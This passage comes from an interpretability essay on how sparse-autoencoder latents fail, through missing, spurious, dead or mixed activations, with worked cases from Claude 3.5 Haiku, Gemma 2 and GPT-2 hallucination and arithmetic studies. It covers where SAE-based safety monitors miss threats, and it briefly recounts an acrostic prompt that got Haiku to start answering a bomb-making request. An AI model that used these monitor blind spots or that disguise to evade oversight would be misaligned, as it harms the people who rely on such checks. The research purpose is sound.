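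These percentages apply only to latents that passed two filters. The researchers excluded a latent if they could not find 15 passages that activated it, or if it was inactive on more than 10% of its own examples after they shortened those examples. Of the 10,000 latents sampled for the main study, 2,061 remained. The filters removed an average of 35% of latents from the SAEs in SAEBench, and between 51% and 79% from the larger SAEs for Gemma 2, with the widest losing the most. In SAEBench, average sensitivity was 0.83 before the second filter and 0.98 after it. Some of the excluded latents may work well but need a longer passage, so 0.83 is not a fair estimate of sensitivity either. But an operator choosing a latent for a monitor still has a problem, because so many latents depend on unknown context.

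### Crowding at the TopK cutoff

Low sensitivity can have several causes. Tian and colleagues regard absorption as one. Another is the cutoff in TopK SAEs. In the earlier example, k was 2 and the scores were 3.1, 2.4, 2.3 and 0.2. If a change of wording lowers the second score from 2.4 to 2.2, that latent becomes inactive, although the evidence for it has hardly changed.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens when a language model paraphrases a text. They define the sensitivity of latent i as

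Sᵢ = E[ P(Aᵢ(x′) = 1) | Aᵢ(x) = 1 ]

where Aᵢ(x) is 1 if the latent is active on text x, and x′ is a random paraphrase of x. The probability is over paraphrases, and the average is over texts on which the latent is active. They define the margin at the cutoff as

m = a₍ₖ₎ − a₍ₖ₊₁₎

where a₍ₖ₎ is the kth-highest score. In the example, m is 2.4 − 2.3 = 0.1. Each active latent also has its own margin, which is its score minus the highest rejected score. The latent with a score of 3.1 has a margin of 0.8 and is much safer.

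Huang and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on GPT-2, with three values of k for each size. They called a latent rare if it was active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors.

| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a margin below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Raising k improved reconstruction but made rare latents less dependable. Dictionary size made almost no difference. For the largest SAE with k at 128, the researchers divided the selected latents into eight equal groups by margin. The shares that dropped out after paraphrasing, from the smallest margins to the largest, were 94.1%, 89.6%, 83.0%, 67.7%, 44.7%, 20.3%, 8.0% and 0.6%.

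The highest of these rates probably overstate the number of lost activations. When k is large, some of the k highest scores are negative, and the SAE selects those latents but sets them to zero. The eight groups contain almost exactly 128 latents for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include latents that were never active. The same general pattern also appears in a JumpReLU SAE, where each latent has its own learned threshold. The share that dropped out fell from 61.8% for latents closest to their thresholds to 1.5% for those farthest away.

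Some of the paraphrases may also have removed what a latent was detecting. One paraphrase changed "Former secretary of state" to "the ex-secretary of state". A latent for the word "former" should become inactive after this change, but a latent for people who have left office should stay active. Huang and colleagues accept that some rare latents may track exact wording, and describe sensitivity as a test of reliability rather than of meaning.

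Huang and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity rose slightly when an SAE allowed more latents to be active (a higher k), and fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million. The results probably differ because the two groups start from different activations. Tian and colleagues model their new passages mostly on a latent's strongest examples, and a higher k makes it easier for a latent to stay active on such passages. Huang and colleagues start from any text on which the latent is active. Raising k from 32 to 128 adds the latents ranked 33rd to 128th, whose weak activations are the easiest to lose. If this explanation is right, a high k is less of a problem for a monitor that responds only to strong activations than for one that responds to any activation.

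Adding words, like changing them, can make an expected latent inactive. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put up to five adjectives in front of nouns and checked which of the noun's latents stayed active. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so its latents should include those for "shovel". They found a substantial mismatch between how much an adjective changes a concept for people and how much it changes the set of active latents. They also note that a TopK SAE cannot avoid this, because once k latents are active, a latent for "yellow" can become active only if another becomes inactive.

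### Repairing the cutoff

Huang and colleagues tried the simplest repair, training the SAE to leave a wider gap at the cutoff, and it made matters worse. The sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.585 to 0.428, reconstruction error quadrupled, and the share of latents that were ever active fell from 97% to 73%.

Their method adds a term to the loss for pairs of texts with the same meaning. For each latent that is active on the original, the term compares the latent's score on the paraphrase with the scores of the eight latents just below the cutoff there. It penalises the SAE unless the latent's score exceeds a smoothed average of those eight by a small amount. This raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.585 to 0.707 on the texts used to choose the settings, and from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts, a gain of 8.8 percentage points. Reconstruction error rose only slightly, from 0.880 to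 0.888. Sensitivity also rose by 1.7 points on a model from the Qwen family, but it fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2, where fewer texts had a small margin to begin with.

Part of the gain may come from latents simply being active more often. In one comparison, the share of rare latents that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share active on a paraphrase of an *unrelated* text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507. A separate check found few false positives on unrelated text, so it is uncertain how much the method increases them. Because the method could reduce missed threats by raising more false alarms, an operator would need to measure both before using it.

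### Dead latents

Researchers call latents that never activate dead, and their number varies enormously between models. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Almost none of the latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3.

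They trace the difference to dimensions of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant on every input. If w is the encoder direction of a latent and μ is the average activation vector, the latent's score before training is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

A latent activates when the sum of two terms is above zero. The first term is the same for every input, and the second depends on what the input contains. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on that dimension, its first term is about −10, and no ordinary input can raise the sum above zero. If the weight is +0.01, the first term is about 10 and the latent is active on every input. The initial weights are random, so chance determines which latents are dead before training begins.

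Simon and colleagues summarise the problem in one number, γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. They derive the expected share of latents whose scores are negative on all of N inputs as

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. When γ is 1, this is about one latent in 100,000. When γ is 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39%. In a TopK SAE, latents can also be dead because others always outscore them. With k at 64 and 8,192 latents, their formula for this case gives 98% when γ is 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ ranked the actual shares of dead latents well before training, with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents with negative scores and 0.89 for latents that others outscored.

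Training revives some dead latents, but slowly. A dead latent has no effect on the reconstruction, so training doesn't adjust its weights, and it can recover only if other parts of the SAE change. In artificial data with γ at 30 or above, between 75% and 90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps. Subtracting μ from the activations before training removes the constant term. For AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5%, which is good evidence for the explanation. Subtracting μ was not enough for the genomic model Evo1, where four directions carry 99% of the variation and most latents point elsewhere. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally solved that problem.

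Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how much text the researcher examines. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that some latents that seemed dead were active, but too rarely for their test to detect. If a latent is active on one token in a million, a random sample of a million tokens has a 37% chance of including none of those tokens. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, counts a latent as dead if it is never active on the study's training documents or training queries. For one model, 29.4% of latents were dead with k at 64, and 4.1% with k at 256. So a higher k can reduce the number of dead latents, even though it made rare ones less dependable in GPT-2. Adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others leave out reduced the share to 0.4% with k at 64.

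A dead latent is hard to classify as a failure because there is no requirement for it to meet. People label a latent by looking at texts that activate it, and a latent that has always been dead has none. With no label and no one relying on it, there is no input on which it should have been active. An engineer would probably call it a manufacturing defect, since it never worked, but that term describes a cause, and a part with a manufacturing defect can still have a failure mode.

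The requirement applies to the SAE as a whole. Somebody who trains an SAE with 32,000 latents expects to use most of them, and if 70% are dead, only 9,600 remain to describe the model. Simon and colleagues found that this loss matters. For a protein model, an SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts after they subtracted the mean, while an ordinary SAE four times as large captured 73. It therefore makes sense to record dead latents as a defect of the whole SAE, which its makers can find by inspection before anyone uses it. The exception is a latent that someone has labelled and that later becomes dead, for example because a developer has compressed the model. That latent has its own requirement to meet, so its activations count as missing.

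### Missing activations in the model

A perfect SAE would have one latent for each of the model's features, active exactly when the feature is. It would have no absorption, dead latents or losses at the TopK cutoff, because these all come from the way an SAE learns or selects its latents. Some low sensitivity might remain, because two passages can look the same to a person while the model's own feature is active on only one of them. Tian and colleagues tested latents and not the underlying activations, so some of their 82 insensitive latents could be accurately tracking features that are themselves insensitive.

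An activation could be missing in the model when it has to identify a word's first letter. A model usually receives a common word as a single token, so it has no direct access to the letters and has to learn the spelling from other text. Suppose it has rarely seen a particular S word spelled out, and its "starts with S" feature is inactive on that word. A probe that works on other S words then detects no S in any layer, and when a user asks for the first letter, the model answers "C". The inactive feature is a failure here because the user's question requires the first letter. It would not be a failure if the same word appeared in a recipe, where the first letter isn't needed.

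A researcher could test this diagnosis by adding the S direction to the activations at that word, at the strength it normally has on words such as "sand". If the model then outputs "S", its later layers can use the feature there, and the missing activation is enough to explain the mistake. If it still outputs "C", something after the feature is also wrong. The absorption tests would miss such words because they exclude every word on which the probe fails. That exclusion is reasonable in a test of SAEs, but the excluded words are the first place to look for missing activations in the model.

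## What counts as a spurious activation?

An activation is spurious if it occurs where, by the standard, there should be none. An activation can also be stronger or weaker than it should be for the text. If an operator monitors the "threat of violence" latent, a spurious activation is a false alarm that sends a harmless message to a moderator. As with missing activations, the cause may be in the SAE, the label or the model.

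### Latents that mix features

An SAE can learn mixed latents if it is allowed too few active latents at once. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on each token, which in a TopK SAE is k. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice between a sparser description and a more accurate one.

Suppose 60% of threats contain swearing. The model has a feature for threats, with direction t, and a feature for swearing, with direction s. The directions have length one and are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when active. If the SAE can use only one latent on each message, it can point that latent along t or halfway between t and s:

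| | Latent along t | Latent halfway between t and s |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on a threat with swearing | 1 | 0 |
| Squared error on a threat without swearing | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average squared error over all threats | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Activation on a threat with swearing | 1 | 1.41 |
| Activation on a threat without swearing | 1 | 0.71 |
| Activation on harmless swearing | 0 | 0.71 |

The mixed latent gives the better reconstruction and is the worse detector. It is equally active on a polite threat and on harmless swearing, so no threshold can separate them. It is also twice as active on a threat with swearing as on one without, although the threat feature has the same strength in both. (The last row assumes that no other latent, such as one for swearing alone, takes the single place.)

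Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this kind of mixing on artificial activations. Their smallest example had five features, with an average of two active at a time, and the first tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, their latents acquired a negative component of it. A latent for French poetry might similarly acquire a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature, which would weaken its activation on a French poem about Harry Potter.

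Their larger example had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average and random correlations between them. They trained SAEs with three values of L0:

- With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the features exactly.
- With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst.
- With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures.

The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 correct directions, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. Training therefore favours the wrong latents, and anyone choosing between the two SAEs by reconstruction error would discard the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from them wherever it starts. Raising L0 late in training did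 not fully correct the latents, but an SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered when they lowered it.

For a language model, nobody knows how many features are active on a token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, since latents that contain parts of the same features will point in similar directions. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of latents also worked best as detectors at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the right one, because in some layers it hardly changes over a wide range of L0 values. One Gemma SAE with an L0 of 750 showed signs of being too sparse for some latents and not sparse enough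 for others.

Raising L0 made rare latents less reliable in the GPT-2 paraphrase experiments and lowered precision in SynthSAEBench, which means more spurious activations. This seems to contradict the toy model, but both results could hold if a higher L0 gives each latent a purer direction while also letting through more weak, mistaken activations. An operator would have to measure false alarms directly instead of relying on either result.

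### Weak activations and labels from top examples

A label based on a latent's top examples may not fit its weaker activations. Lindsey and colleagues describe a latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose top examples are about making weapons. It also activates, more weakly, on making other things. A weak activation on a cake recipe is spurious if the latent's label is "making a weapon", but correct if the label is "making something, especially a weapon".

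A threshold that discards activations too weak to resemble the top examples can also discard real cases, because weak activations are sometimes the only sign of one. Lindsey and colleagues found this latent while studying a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and asked the model how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and started to comply before declining. On the spelled-out word, two latents related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on an undisguised request. A threshold of 50% would have removed false alarms about cakes, but it would also have missed this request.

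Some activations that look spurious turn out to be useful. Haiku has a latent that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues also found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which contained no written sum. The model was about to write the year of publication, and because the journal's first volume came out in 1960, the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this latent with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's most likely year changed from 1995 to 1998. The latent was being used for the same kind of addition as usual, so a label such as "arithmetic problems" would have been too narrow.

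An analyst should check what an unexpected activation does before recording it as spurious. For example, a latent labeled "weapons" might also activate on cake recipes. If ablating it there makes the model worse at writing recipes, the model uses that activation and the label needs correcting. If ablation changes nothing, the activation may be harmless interference.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer

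The best-documented candidate for a spurious activation inside a model comes from the same study. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why Haiku sometimes admits that it lacks information and sometimes invents an answer. They read the model through a transcoder with 30 million latents and then tested their findings by intervening on the model itself. The circuit they propose has four steps:

1. Features that are active in any dialogue between a human and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
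2. If the question contains a name, "unknown name" features also become active and strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name belongs to somebody the model has learned about, features for that person activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features.
4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

The researchers compared four names: Michael Jordan, the basketball player; Michael Batkin, whom they made up; Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study; and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher much better known than Batson.

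| Question | "Known answer" features | "Can't answer" features | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Strongly active | Inactive or weak | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Weak | Active | Declines |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Several active, but weaker than for Jordan | Partly suppressed | Names a famous paper that Karpathy did not write |

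Haiku attributed "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" to Karpathy. This was a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field. But we still need to explain why the model guessed at all, when it had declined to guess for Batson.

The interventions support the proposed circuit. For Batkin, the model normally began to decline to answer with 99.7% probability. Boosting the "known answer" features to five times their reference strength reduced this to 9%, and "Chess" became the most likely reply, at 51%. For Jordan, inhibiting the same features led to replies such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified". For Batson, a fivefold boost made the model state that he had written several papers, though it still did not name one. At fifteen times the reference strength, it described him as an American author and invented a book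 called "The Batson Principle".

In the Karpathy example, the researchers did the reverse. When they inhibited the "known answer" features, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to name a paper. This is good evidence that the "known answer" features contributed to the false citation. Without this evidence, their activity in that dialogue could be explained as a side effect with no influence on the reply.

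Lindsey and colleagues point out that their interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' activations on the original prompts, which suggests that the circuit includes only part of the mechanism. One intervention, boosting the "unknown name" features twentyfold in the Jordan dialogue, did not make the model decline, and "Basketball" kept a probability of 99%. Overall, the researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The study therefore shows that a hallucination can arise in this way, but not how often it does.

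The strength of an activation matters as well as its presence. The "known answer" features were also active for Batkin, at 28% of their strength for Jordan, and the model still declined. If any activity of these features on an unknown person counts as spurious, the Batkin dialogue contains a misfire with no visible effect. An engineer would probably prefer to set a limit on acceptable activity, just as a relay may be allowed to leak a tiny current when open. But the limit would depend on how much activity it takes to suppress the "can't answer" features, which could vary from one prompt to another.

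### Related latents in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar latents in Gemma 2. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two facts correctly and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each latent they then calculated

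s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A latent's score for each type of entity is the fraction of known entities on which it is active minus the fraction of unknown ones, so a latent that is active on every known entity and no unknown one scores 1. Each latent has four scores, one for each type of entity, and the general latent for known entities is the one whose lowest score is highest. Reversing the subtraction gives a general latent for unknown entities. The known-entity latent is active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity latent is active on the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

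Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the chat version of the model decline almost every question about unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model gave a date of birth for a made-up player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Both interventions were very strong, at about twice the length of the whole activation vector. Ferrando and colleagues separately altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model declined much less often.

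Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated part of this work on the smallest Gemma 2 model. The latents still separated known from unknown entities. The known-entity latent was more active on a random known entity than on a random unknown one about 87% of the time, and the unknown-entity latent was more active on the unknown one about 75% of the time. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

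Che and Li then set the unknown-entity latent to a high value that it does reach on ordinary text. The share of questions the model declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. To test the known-entity latent, they used 500 pairs of questions, with each pair referring to the same thing by a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model was 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common name. Copying the entire activation vector from the common-name question into the rare-name one recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none of it.

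This is strong evidence that the two latents are better as indicators than as controls. If the known-entity latent is active on an unknown song, a researcher may draw the wrong conclusion, but the model's reply will probably change little. However, changing a latent at only one token may underestimate its importance. When Che and Li removed a direction linked to refusal at one token and layer, refusals fell by 6 points, compared with 45 when they removed it everywhere. That could also explain why Ferrando and colleagues saw a large effect when they altered all of the model's weights. The replication did not cover Haiku, where the interventions changed whole groups of features, though at strengths far beyond the ordinary range.

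### Was the activation on Karpathy wrong?

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the Haiku research for general readers, calls this kind of error a "misfire" of the known-answer circuit. Whether the "known answer" features themselves misfired depends on what they represent:

| What the features represent | Activity on Karpathy | Where the error lies |
|---|---|---|
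| The model can answer this question | Spurious | In these features |
| The model can recall some facts about this person | Correct | In a later step |
| The name is familiar | Correct | In a later step |

Under the first description, the features should have been inactive, because the model could not name one of Karpathy's papers. Under the third, they were correctly active, and the mistake was to suppress the "can't answer" features merely because the name was familiar. The second description is close to the definition Ferrando and colleagues used for known entities. Karpathy would probably meet it, since Haiku had evidently learned about his field. Even when the researchers inhibited the features and the model declined to answer, it credited him with "numerous influential papers".

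The names Lindsey and colleagues gave the features do not settle the matter. They group "known answer" and "known entity" features together and describe them as active on questions about people and things the model is likely to know about, which fits all three descriptions. They also label the "unknown name" features partly by their role in the circuit. These would be features for last names if judged only by the texts that activate them.

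Other research suggests that models represent familiarity separately from the ability to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In all four, simple measures of how widely activity spread across neurons distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. But the smallest model gave consistently correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 19. Brzezinka also found it much harder to tell from the activations which answers about famous athletes would be right.

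*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a related difficulty with hallucinations that draw on what a model has learned about the subject, as the Karpathy answer seems to. A model trained to decline 1,000 such cases declined only 33% of new ones. The paper's explanation is that the activations behind these hallucinations have too little in common. If so, a model may have no simple feature for "I can answer this", and familiarity may be the nearest substitute it learned in training. Neither study examined Haiku, so this evidence makes the familiarity description more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

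A more direct test would separate the two properties. The four questions put to Haiku leave one combination out:

| | Model can answer | Model cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Jordan's sport | A paper by Karpathy |
| Unfamiliar name | Not tested | Batkin's sport, a paper by Batson |

To test whether the features track a known answer or a familiar name, a researcher could tell the model that Michael Batkin plays tennis and then ask which sport he plays. Features for a known answer should become active, while features for a familiar name should stay inactive. The researcher could also ask several questions about Karpathy, some of which the model can answer. If the features are equally active on all of them, they probably track the person and not the answer. The features are less active on Karpathy than on Jordan, but this doesn't distinguish the two descriptions, because Karpathy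 is both less famous and the subject of a harder question. Writing down the competing descriptions before the test would stop the researcher from later combining them into one that fits either result, such as "can answer, or has heard of the person".

The model could not name a paper by Karpathy, so the "can't answer" features should have been active enough to make it decline, and they were not. An analyst can record this failure as a missing activation without settling what the "known answer" features represent.

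The repair depends on what the features should represent. If they should represent the ability to answer, developers could train the model on questions about famous people that it cannot answer, so that the features become inactive on those questions. If they represent familiarity, making them inactive on Karpathy would damage an accurate feature that the model may need elsewhere, so developers would instead have to change how later components respond to it. Those components can also cause failures when a signal to decline is present. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that such signals often arose too late or too weakly to prevent an answer.

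## Can a correct activation be used wrongly downstream?

Eight of the 100 missed threats in the invented monitoring example remain unexplained. A probe detected the threat in the model's activations, yet the model polished the message anyway. Suppose the model has a feature for threats, and it was active on all eight messages, as it should have been. The failure must then lie in what later components did with the feature. There are three possibilities:

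- *Ignored*: no later component responds to the feature on this text.
- *Outweighed*: the feature makes the model more likely to decline, but something else, such as the polite wording of the request, has a stronger effect in the other direction.
- *Acted on wrongly*: later components respond to the feature in a way that makes the reply worse, for example by making the threat more menacing.

Baker and colleagues call this kind of error "misuse". Their example is a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The visual system still carries nearly all the information about where an object is, but the person reaches to the wrong side. They describe misuse as another kind of misrepresentation, but separating the two is useful for failure analysis because they call for repairs in different places. Here, "misrepresentation" means only that the activation has the wrong value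 for the input, and "misuse" means that a correct value has the wrong effect.

We can distinguish a correct activation from its misuse only if the standard for judging the activation is independent of its effect. Suppose the threat feature *always* made the model word messages with extra care. We could then say that the feature represents "wording needs care" and that later components use it properly. A claim of misuse is more convincing if the feature usually has the right effect, or if somebody has stated what effect it should have. Baker and colleagues add that what counts as misuse can change, because systems repurpose representations. For example, a brain region that may have evolved to represent faces and objects now also handles written words.

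### When the right answer is available

In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model gives a wrong answer even though it assigned substantial probability to the right one. They put 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine models trained to follow instructions. At the first token of each answer, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. When the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model gave "Saint" 24%, "C" 13% and "St" 12%, which add up to about half of the probability. But the models always output the most likely single token, which here was "Mos", at 31%.

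The researchers counted the right answer as available if its tokens had a total probability of at least 20%. This table shows six of the nine models:

| Model | Wrong answers out of 3,000 | Right answer available | Right answer available and first token wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion parameters | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
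| Llama, 1 billion | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The percentages are shares of the wrong answers. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the number of errors with the right answer available rose, from 401 to 780 for Llama.

The third column overstates how often a model had the right answer and failed to give it. In about 80% of the cases it counts, the first token was correct but the rest of the answer was wrong, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not show that the model assigned any probability to "Adam Smith". The last column excludes these cases.

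Even the last column contains two kinds of error. With Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model favoured the right answer overall, but the rule for choosing a token picked a wrong one. On average, though, the wrong token was more probable than all the right answer's tokens combined, by a factor of 1.13 in the smallest models of both families and 1.45 to 1.65 in the largest. So in most of the larger models' errors, the wrong answer probably had more support. Yeom and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, since the probability of the wrong token rose with size in the tuned models and stayed near 30% in the untuned ones.

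These are output probabilities, so they do not show whether a feature for the right answer was active earlier. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied questions on which a model ranked the wrong first token highest, and tried to decode the right one from the middle layers. They did this for eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The right token counted as readable only if it scored higher than all the decoys, which were up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. A trained probe could read the right token in 27–31% of these failures, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels. However, three decoding methods all agreed on only 10–16% of the failures, so whether an answer counts as present depends partly on the method.

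*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in much larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but often failed to recall them, and reasoning before answering helped them recall many of those facts. These failures may not be misuse of a correct activation, because a fact can be stored in the weights without activating any feature on a particular question. The failure would then be a missing activation.

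### A check that runs too early

A clearer case comes from Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*. They gave four small models simple sums with worked solutions and tested whether the models could tell valid solutions from invalid ones. In one kind of invalid solution, the two numbers disagree: "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." In another, the same error appears twice: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models could complete the sum correctly every time. But Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which classified about 60% of test pairs correctly when the numbers disagreed, managed only 12% when the error appeared twice. (Each pair contained one valid and one invalid solution, and the model had to get both right.)

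The researchers traced the checking to attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits of the two written numbers. If the numbers match, the model tends to accept the solution. A probe could read the true sum only in higher layers, after this comparison. Information passes from lower layers to higher ones, so the heads could not use that sum.

To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points, with little loss on the other kind. This is good evidence that the model can use the sum if it is available at an early enough layer.

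The feature for the sum is right and the heads compare digits correctly, but the sum arrives after the comparison. Baker and colleagues count a state as unusable by another part of the system if it cannot influence that part fast enough. By that standard, the heads cannot use the sum, which is not quite the same as misusing it.

### Which part failed?

If the relay in the press closes properly and the motor still does not start, the relay has met its requirement, and an analyst should not record the failure against it. The fault may be in the motor or in the interface, meaning the connection between the parts and the properties that must match across it, such as voltage and timing. A supply that delivers 12 volts and a motor built for 24 can both meet their own specifications and still not work together.

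The validation gap is an interface failure of this kind, caused by timing. The Saint Basil's Cathedral error is also an interface failure, because the model spread its support over several tokens but the rule for choosing an answer compared tokens one at a time. Yeom and colleagues suggest grouping tokens that mean the same thing before choosing, which would fix this without retraining the model.

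Engineers can also locate a fault by replacing a part with one they know works. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents, did something similar with the receiving step. It asked models what they had read in a situation as well as what they chose to do, and most wrong actions followed correct reading. When a model's answers got the decisive facts right, ordinary code that combined those answers corrected the decision. This suggests that the combining step had failed. But the model answers direct questions in a separate run, and the same information may not have been active when it chose its action.

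Inside a model, the receiver is often a sum. Each attention head and MLP adds a vector to the main stream of activations. If these vectors are c₁ to cₙ, and u and v are the output directions for the right and wrong tokens, the right token's lead is

(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)·(u − v)

apart from the starting activations and a rescaling before the final step. Suppose the component that carries the right answer contributes +4 to the lead, and three others contribute −1, −2 and −2. The total is −1, so the wrong token wins. Removing either of the −2 contributions would fix the answer, and so would raising the +4 to 6. The arithmetic does not identify which component was wrong.

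Electricians face the same problem when three heaters, each drawing 5 amps, blow a 13-amp fuse. Each heater is within its rating, and the fault lies in putting all three on one circuit. An analyst could blame a single component of a model only if someone had specified how much that component may contribute on this text, and nobody has.

Ruscio and Thompson's results show how many repairs can work. They found questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another, then copied activations from the successful run into the failing one. Success here means that the right first token ranked highest:

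| Activations copied | Failures repaired, across eight models |
|---|---|
| Main stream entering the last quarter of the layers | 56–89% |
| MLP outputs in the last quarter | 50–90% |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24–64% |
| Outputs from a middle group of layers | 39–74% |

The first row is a reason not to blame the last quarter, because those layers usually produced the right token when they received better input. The second row shows that changing only their MLPs could also be enough. (Each model had just 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough.)

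A simpler edit strengthened the right token's direction in the final activations to the level typical of correct answers. The right token then ranked first in 83–92% of all failures, whereas random changes of the same size almost never had this effect. But when the models finished their answers, only 31–38% were correct. The edit therefore repaired one step of the answer, and it required knowing the right answer in advance.

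*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a single component is at fault. Asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model answers 8 and the 3-billion-parameter model answers 14. In the smaller model, a linear probe could read the correct count almost perfectly from the first layer onward. One MLP near the end of the model changed the leading candidate from 12 to 8.

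Venkatesh concludes that this MLP overwrites a correct count, but some of the evidence suggests otherwise. Just before the MLP, the leading candidate was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the later layers were already failing to express the count. Removing the MLP left the answer for ten apples at 8, changed the answer for twelve apples from 8 to 16, and made the correct answer for eight apples wrong. The probe may also have measured the length of the prompt, which grows by one token with every apple. In the larger model, replacing a late MLP's output with an average value changed the answer for eleven apples from 14 to the correct 11, but gave 11 for ten apples and 13 for twelve. That MLP contributes to the error, but several earlier MLPs write and erase the same wrong number.

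When no single component stands out as the cause, an analyst can record the failure at the point where the components' contributions are combined, for example as "right answer outweighed at the output". The analyst can then treat the individual components as possible causes.

### Activity is weak evidence of influence

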